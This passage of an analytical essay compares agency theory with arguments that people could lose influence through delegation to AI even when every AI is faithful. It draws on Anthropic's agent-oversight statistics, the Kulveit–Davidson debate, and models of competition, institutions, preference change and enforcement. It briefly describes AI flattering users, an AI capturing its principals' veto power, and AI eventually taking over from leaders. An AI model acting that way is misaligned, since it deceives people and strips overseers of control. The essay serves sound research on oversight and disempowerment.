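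Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve every step, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users therefore supervise differently, and these figures don't justify concluding that they have stopped supervising.

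The longest turns also grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling somewhat. The median turn stayed short, at about 45 seconds. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Delegation is also becoming more widespread. In a later report, Anthropic found that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a code-hosting site, had more than doubled since late 2025.

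The simple spatial model predicts all of this growth without any ratchet if agents are improving. The model also fits another of Anthropic's findings, since its principals delegate more when they know less. When companies built their own agents on Claude, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, where step-by-step approval is less practical.

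The comparison between new and experienced users could mislead in either direction. Users who had a bad experience may have left before their 750th session, so their retreat would not appear in the figures. Some of the increase may reflect people changing an inconvenient default setting. To detect a ratchet, a researcher would have to look at how users respond to a serious failure, or to an update that makes the agent worse. If they went back to approving each step, they would be retreating. Anthropic made a retreat of this kind when it suspended live internet access for its evaluations.

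Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, work out when such a retreat is worthwhile. They start by observing that an agent's mistakes tend to cluster, because a false belief from one step remains in its working notes and misleads it at the next. On 78 coding sessions held back for testing, a model that used the history of mistakes predicted new ones better than one that ignored it. The sessions contained only 52 mistakes, and the researchers call this analysis exploratory.

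As an invented example, suppose an agent makes 0.5 mistakes an hour, and each mistake raises that rate by 1, an effect that halves every hour. Each mistake costs 10. A supervisor can prevent mistakes by taking over, but this costs an extra 8 an hour. She should then be in charge whenever the agent's mistake rate would be above 0.8, so she should take over right after a mistake and hand the work back about an hour and three-quarters later. Each takeover saves about 4.9, and more if we count the further mistakes that the prevented ones would have caused. If handing the work over and back cost 10, she might do better to leave the agent alone.

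Switching costs therefore discourage retreat here too, but only temporarily, because Yan and colleagues model the person as a costly but reliable controller who stays competent. If she lost her skill while the agent worked, taking over would save less each time, and eventually she would have no reason to do it.

### What decides between ratchet and retreat

Principals can react to drift only if they learn about it, and the people who notice it must reach somebody willing to act. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, welfare recipients complained for years about debts they didn't owe, but their complaints went to the same government that ran the scheme. It stopped using the automated method only in November 2019, about four years after the scheme began, when it was about to concede a court case over one of the debts. It later agreed to repay around A$721 million. By contrast, the DMV acted on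 Waymo within a week, partly because it didn't run the cars it was judging.

The principal also needs another way to get the work done. If the legislature kept enough specialists to limit its expertise loss to 1, it would revoke the delegation at a distance of 2.45 instead of 2.83. If the loss were 12, it would tolerate an agency 4.1 away, about twice as far as it would accept at the start. An organisation can keep an alternative available by having people do some of the work or by paying a second supplier, though both cost money every year and seem wasteful until something goes wrong.

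Finally, whether a delegation lasts depends on what happens if politicians can't agree. Three American surveillance powers, including one that let the FBI demand business records, lapsed in March 2020 because politicians did not agree to renew them. Disagreement would normally keep a delegation in place, but these laws had expiry dates, so without agreement the powers ended.

Waymo needs a permit to drive, so the state can stop it by withdrawing the permit, but most delegation to AI needs no permit. An office can start using an AI system to draft letters or rank applications without a vote, a licence or an expiry date, and thousands of offices can do so separately. To reverse this, a legislature would have to pass a law, against the wishes of any office that could no longer do the work without the system.

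## Losses that occur even when every agent is faithful

An office may be entirely happy with an AI system it can no longer work without. Jan Kulveit thinks people could still lose their influence if this were true everywhere and every AI did what its immediate principal wants and would approve of. He said so in a reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical post by Tom Davidson, who had earlier co-written the review of the agency literature. By Kulveit's standard, which is an ordinary one, a faithful AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad.

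The case of ideal agents is the strictest test of whether gradual disempowerment adds anything to agency theory. If all agents are ideal, every agency cost is zero, so any remaining loss must come from something else. Kulveit and colleagues expect such losses, warning that society as a whole could drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows the goals it was given.

### Competition between principals

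Consider two companies that each pay people $20 million a year to check their AI's work. AI reviewers would cost $6 million less, and because the AI is faithful, the quality of the work would stay the same. But the human reviewers spend half of their wages on the two companies' products, so each time a company replaces its reviewers, both companies lose $5 million in sales. The table shows their yearly profits in millions of dollars, starting from 20 each.

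| | B keeps its reviewers | B replaces its reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its reviewers | A earns 20, B earns 20 | A earns 15, B earns 21 |
| A replaces its reviewers | A earns 21, B earns 15 | A earns 16, B earns 16 |

Whatever B does, A earns $1 million more by replacing its reviewers, and the same is true of B. Both replace them and earn $16 million each, although each would have earned $20 million if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

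The numbers are invented, but the structure comes from *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026). The companies in its model foresee that layoffs will destroy demand, but they automate anyway because most of the damage falls on their rivals. A monopolist would bear the full $10 million in damage, so it would keep its reviewers. If ten companies shared the market, each would bear only $1 million of the damage it caused, so its gain from replacing its reviewers would grow from $1 million to $5 million.

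If each company had to pay a $5 million tax for replacing its reviewers, equal to the damage this does to the other company, both would keep them. A universal basic income wouldn't change their decisions, because a company would receive the extra demand whether or not it automated.

The model shows that such a trap is possible, but not that the economy is in one. Its basic version assumes that owners spend nothing on the companies' products and that displaced workers recover only part of their lost income. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, companies would automate too little rather than too much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely soon, since workers displaced in the past suffered large, lasting losses of earnings.

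Still, the table meets the demanding standard for reversing a conclusion of agency theory. The owners delegate willingly and foresee exactly what their agents will do, yet they end up worse off than if neither had delegated. An economist would reply that this is an externality, a cost that one party's decision imposes on others. Arthur Pigou analysed externalities in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), half a century before agency theory.

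More faithful agents can make the problem worse. Suppose the AI were slightly unreliable, so that a company without human reviewers lost $2 million a year to mistakes. Replacing the reviewers would then save only $4 million and cost the company $5 million in sales, so both companies would keep them and earn $20 million. Once the AI became perfectly faithful, both would replace their reviewers and earn $16 million. Removing a potential agency cost of $2 million would leave each owner $4 million worse off. Economists have known since Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's work in 1956 that fixing one flaw in a market can do harm when another remains, but studying either company and its AI alone would not reveal the harm here.

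The owners in the table lose money, but the reviewers were also the people who could have objected to what the AI was doing. In a similar dilemma from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, two dominant AI platforms must each choose between phasing in automation with guarantees for human workers and automating fully. A platform that holds back alone loses its clients. People may also lose influence while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that human workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient, they could win even when their work reflects human values less well.

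### Institutions as principals

So far each AI has had an identifiable owner. Kulveit expects that the AI systems of governments and large companies will instead serve the institution, not the people who nominally run it. He thinks the person in charge is often closer to a servant of the organisation than to its principal. He argued to Davidson that if the US government's AI systems are faithful to the state in general, officials will end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems are faithful to the president, he argued, the country moves from a republic towards a personal dictatorship, which both citizens and the rest of the state would resist.

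Davidson asked why the people in office wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI faithful to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people.

A possible answer is that no single person can change the goals. Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, imagines a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AI internally. Some officials want the AI's written principles to put world peace first, and others want them to put domestic interests first. The principles become a muddled mixture of both, and factions keep competing to edit them. In the end, the AI promotes the growth of one power structure and permanently marginalises everyone else.

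This can hurt even the factions. For example, say three ministries can each add a rule to the AI's instructions. Each rule benefits the ministry that adds it by 3 and harms each of the other two by 2. Every ministry does better by adding its rule, whatever the others do. But if all three add their rules and the AI follows them perfectly, each ministry gains 3 and loses 4, which leaves it 1 worse off than if none had added a rule.

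Agency theorists have studied this kind of problem for decades. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston showed in *Common Agency* (1986) that several principals who separately reward one agent generally do worse than if they acted together, at least when they can't observe the agent's effort. Work on voters and shareholders as collective principals covers the difficulty of agreeing on instructions.

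Kulveit's stronger claim, that an institution can have interests that none of its members hold, is harder to fit into agency theory. Jensen and Meckling called the company a legal fiction and warned against treating it as a person with its own motives. But one can restate the claim without doing so. If organisations promote officials who help them grow and dismiss those who don't, the organisations' decisions will favour growth even if no official values it for its own sake. A faithful AI could then keep serving that goal after the officials no longer mattered. Charitable trusts are a modest precedent, since trustees may have to follow a founder's terms long after the founder has died. But courts still control trusts and can change a purpose that no longer makes sense.

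### Changing what principals want

The investor told her trading system not to buy tobacco shares. Over several years, the articles she reads and the AI companions she talks to persuade her that such rules are old-fashioned, then that she needn't approve large trades, and finally that she needn't look at the account. The system follows each new instruction exactly, so her agency cost is zero judged by what she wants now, even though she has given away nearly all of the control she wanted at the start.

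Agency theory takes the principal's wishes as given, so it offers no way to choose between these two verdicts. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes human preferences as well as reflecting them. Machines can now spread ideas too. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an emotionally volatile persona that called itself Sydney. People wrote about it, and their writing became training data. A few lines of prompting could later make other companies' models adopt the same persona. This did little harm, but the persona survived partly because AI systems could easily reproduce it.

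Advice from a single system may change people too. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that an AI that can only talk gains influence over events as its user stops second-guessing it. The harm an answer can do depends on how readily the user acts on it, and earlier answers change that. A developer who checks before release that no single answer could do much harm may therefore miss harm that becomes possible later.

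Davidson expects people to stay in control of culture as long as they have most of the money, because they will decide what sells. He also expects people whom AI exploits to visibly do badly and lose status, and others to copy those who are flourishing. Kulveit replied that this treats culture too much like an ordinary market, in which consumers arrive with fixed tastes. His example was anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have almost no economic power but influence political debate among some very rich Americans.

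Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that make culture and so would still control what shapes their preferences. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf, apparently Duvenaud, asked why people already produce clickbait. The owners of clickbait want money or influence, and competition rewards whichever company captures the most attention. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud added that viewers may regret the time they spend on clickbait videos and producers may know it, but producers who switch to something more educational lose their audience. Giving each of them a faithful AI wouldn't change what the market rewards.

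A commenter under Davidson's post doubted that the richest side would win. If groups that favour human control paid for only 1% of the AI systems producing content, their content might still be nearly as engaging as everyone else's, because there is a limit to how engaging anything can be. People could then choose it because they found its message more appealing. A change of mind also isn't a loss if good arguments caused it. The same commenter said that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire partly because few defenders of the aristocracy were as witty, but also because he was right about a lot of things.

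Economists call preferences that depend on the economy itself endogenous preferences, and Samuel Bowles reviewed the subject under that title in 1998. In 1978, Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman concluded that when advertising changes people's tastes, companies advertise too much, whether the outcome is judged by the old tastes or the new ones. A researcher could apply the same test to the investor. If she is worse off by both her old preferences and her new ones, she has clearly lost out. But if she sincerely prefers her new life, somebody has to decide which of her preferences counts, and economics can't settle that.

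### Enforcement that depends on people

A principal's rights are of little use if nobody will enforce them. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a government that no longer needs its citizens may lose its reason to protect those rights, even if all of its AI systems are faithful.

Economists call an agreement self-enforcing when the parties keep it because each would lose more by breaking it than it would gain. Lester Telser set out a theory of such agreements in 1980. Suppose a government could gain 100 once by seizing its citizens' savings, but the citizens would respond by withholding work and taxes worth 20 a year. The government would lose 200 over ten years, so it leaves the savings alone. If AI took over most of the work and the citizens could withhold only 5 a year, the government would lose 50 over ten years, less than the 100 it would gain.

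Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models the same problem as a bargain between people and AI. An agreement has to leave each side at least as well off as it would be if bargaining failed. But failed bargaining might cost people some of what they had before AI existed, so both sides could accept a peaceful deal that still leaves people worse off than they were then.

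Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands. In Mohseni's model, people then need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as before. An AI that cares nothing for people will give them that much only if their help accounts for more than a fifth of its full output. If it could produce 90% of that output without them, their help would account for only 10%, and the bargain would leave them worse off than before. Once the AI didn't need them at all, they could keep their old standard of living only if they could impose losses on it worth more than a fifth of its full output.

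The AI in Mohseni's argument has goals of its own, so it isn't a faithful agent. But Mohseni notes that if AI is only a tool, people are bargaining with whoever controls it. Most citizens would then face a government or a group of companies with obedient machines, and their bargaining position would be much the same as if the AI had its own goals. Mohseni assumes rather than proves that AI will stop depending on people, and allows that new tasks for people might keep appearing.

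Davidson asked why any of this would make people more dependent on the state, since property rights already rest on it completely. The reply, apparently from Duvenaud, was that being able to work limits the harm from losing property. Someone who loses her savings but can still earn a wage won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension might. In the interview, Duvenaud also expected people living on state payments to become something like full-time activists, since they could get richer only by persuading the government to pay their group more. Governments might find this so disruptive that they tried to reduce citizens' influence.

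The historical evidence for this argument is disputed. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxpayers. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found in 2011 that it didn't generally make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Being needed also doesn't reliably protect people. The Soviet state depended on its peasants' grain in 1932, yet millions of them starved.

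A government that can do without its people does not necessarily have a motive to hurt them. Mohseni cites an argument by Barnett (2024) that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. Similarly, a government with obedient machines would not need to force anyone to work. It might look after its citizens out of habit, law or kindness, but its promises to them would no longer be self-enforcing.

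### Davidson's objections

Davidson accepts many of these mechanisms but doubts that they would disempower everyone. In his view, the convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI or leave a few people in power. He guesses that all humans losing power despite faithful AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Davidson's economic argument is that if people stop earning wages, income goes to the owners of capital, who by default are human and can have superhuman AI invest for them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between copies might drive their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson agrees that this would concentrate wealth enormously, since few people own much capital, but the wealth would still belong to humans.

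Kulveit objected that it is hard to own a fair share of a radically changing economy. Kulveit and colleagues note that English landowners started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The reply on Kulveit's behalf added that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another commenter pointed out that AI systems would face at least the same restrictions, so the restrictions would favour wealthy humans with access to the best investments, not AI. That seems right, and it supports Davidson's prediction of concentrated power.

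Davidson also argues that the people at the top would notice the danger. He counts only a few leading companies and countries, run by perhaps dozens of people, who could all ask a truthful AI adviser where their decisions were leading. They would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

The example of the two companies in the table supports his point. If each promises to keep its reviewers for as long as the other does, a company that breaks the promise gains $1 million in the first year and loses $4 million in every later year. Even with ten companies, cheating brings in $5 million once and then costs $4 million a year, so it pays only for a company that ignores everything after the second year. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no voluntary agreement between companies would enforce itself, but the companies in their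 model decide only once, so their conclusion doesn't rule out cooperation over many years. Cheating does become more attractive, however, if the other companies take years to notice it.

Another reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* made the related objection, in an online comment, that human owners will remain aware of what their AI does and can redirect it if they dislike the results. The reader added that companies today mostly serve their shareholders. One of the paper's authors answered that he had little idea what his own shares were doing, and that the worst effects would come from competition as a whole. A chief executive can shut down a harmful department but can't stop rival companies from running similar ones. In the table, an owner who redirects her AI alone and brings back the reviewers earns 15 instead of 16, so the power to redirect an AI helps only if the owners use it together.

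The two sides disagree mainly about whether they would do so. Duvenaud says he isn't certain, and that for him it depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. AI diplomats might negotiate an end to an arms race, or they might compete to make threats that nobody could withdraw. He thinks people might be fine if coordination is easy, but may knowingly walk into the trap if it is hard.

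David Krueger, also an author of the paper, appears to have added that cooperation creates a gain that the parties have to divide. Restraint is worth $8 million a year to the two companies together. If one insists on $5 million and the other on $4 million, their demands exceed the total and they get nothing. Krueger also expects some leaders to accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and their AI takes over afterwards. Others would then have to follow to compete, even if they cared about the longer term.

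Krueger's main worry, though, is that safe AI will perform much worse than unsafe AI, so competition will stop people from using it even after researchers have learned how to build it. This may well happen, but it supports Davidson's point. An unfaithful AI doesn't meet this argument's condition that every agent is faithful, even if its owner chose it because it was cheaper. *The Veto Variable* (2026) raises a similar difficulty, arguing that people could keep formal authority and lose real influence without any competition, because a single AI that served their welfare might find it rational to capture their veto power. An AI that did this without its principal's approval wouldn't count as faithful here either.

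Good advice may not reach everyone. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that faithful AI advisers are the biggest reason for hope, but governments might keep the best systems for themselves and allow the public only limited versions that wouldn't help anyone organise against them. Davidson tried to make the strongest case he could that everyone might be disempowered even with faithful AI. He suggested that companies might learn to build truthful AI but not sell it, because customers preferred flattery. He found the case more convincing than he had expected, but still didn't think the threat was large, because employees would have strong reasons to want the truth and companies could use truthful models internally.

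He also denies that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. He argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so refusing to hand over control to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. This is a good answer to anyone who measures influence by how many decisions people make personally, but a weaker one for someone whose government uses an AI that is faithful to somebody else.

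Davidson's objections weaken the claim that all humans would lose power much more than the claim that the general public would. If a few hundred owners and officials controlled faithful AI, their agency costs would be close to zero and billions of people would have little say. Davidson calls that power concentration and considers it a serious risk. Duvenaud's forecast is similar. He thinks people will most likely lose their connection to the state gradually, and that something faster, such as a coup, will follow.

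### The combination

Each of these losses belongs to an existing field, though only some of those fields are part of agency theory.

| Source of the loss | Theory that studies it | Does agency theory cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between principals | Externalities | No, because the harm falls outside each contract |
| Institutions as principals | Common agency and collective principals | Mostly |
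| Changes in what people want | Endogenous preferences | No, because it takes wishes as given |
| Enforcement that depends on people | Self-enforcing contracts | Partly, since some models do without outside enforcement |

None of these ideas is new, but Kulveit and colleagues add a claim about how the losses combine. The usual remedy for an externality is a tax, which needs a government willing to impose it. Voters can replace an unwilling government, but only if they still want to and if courts and officials respect the result. Each remedy relies on another part of society that AI may be weakening at the same time. They argue that redistribution has a further drawback, because it protects people from a failing economy by making them depend more on the state.

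Davidson asked why the economy, culture and the state wouldn't keep one another in reasonable shape if they reinforce one another and all three start out that way.

The total loss depends on how strongly economic and political losses affect each other, and in which direction. If AI directly removes 10 points of people's economic influence, and each point lost in either the economy or politics removes half a point in the other, the losses settle at about 13 points in the economy and 7 in politics. If each point lost in one removed nine-tenths of a point in the other, they would settle at about 53 and 47. At a full point or more, they would keep growing until no influence remained. But if voters reacted to economic losses by forcing the government to reverse half a point for every point still lost, the original 10-point loss would shrink to less than 7. Nobody has measured these effects. *Gradual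 Disempowerment* gives historical examples of influence spreading in harmful directions but does not estimate how strong the effects are.

The claim that social scientists have already studied this problem is much weaker than the claim that agency theory already covers it. The first claim is largely true of the problem's separate parts, and a reader who knew all four fields would recognise most of the argument. But someone who relied on agency theory alone would look for the problem between each principal and her AI, and would recommend closer monitoring, better incentives or more careful selection. These remedies are meant to make agents faithful, so they have nothing to correct when every AI already is.
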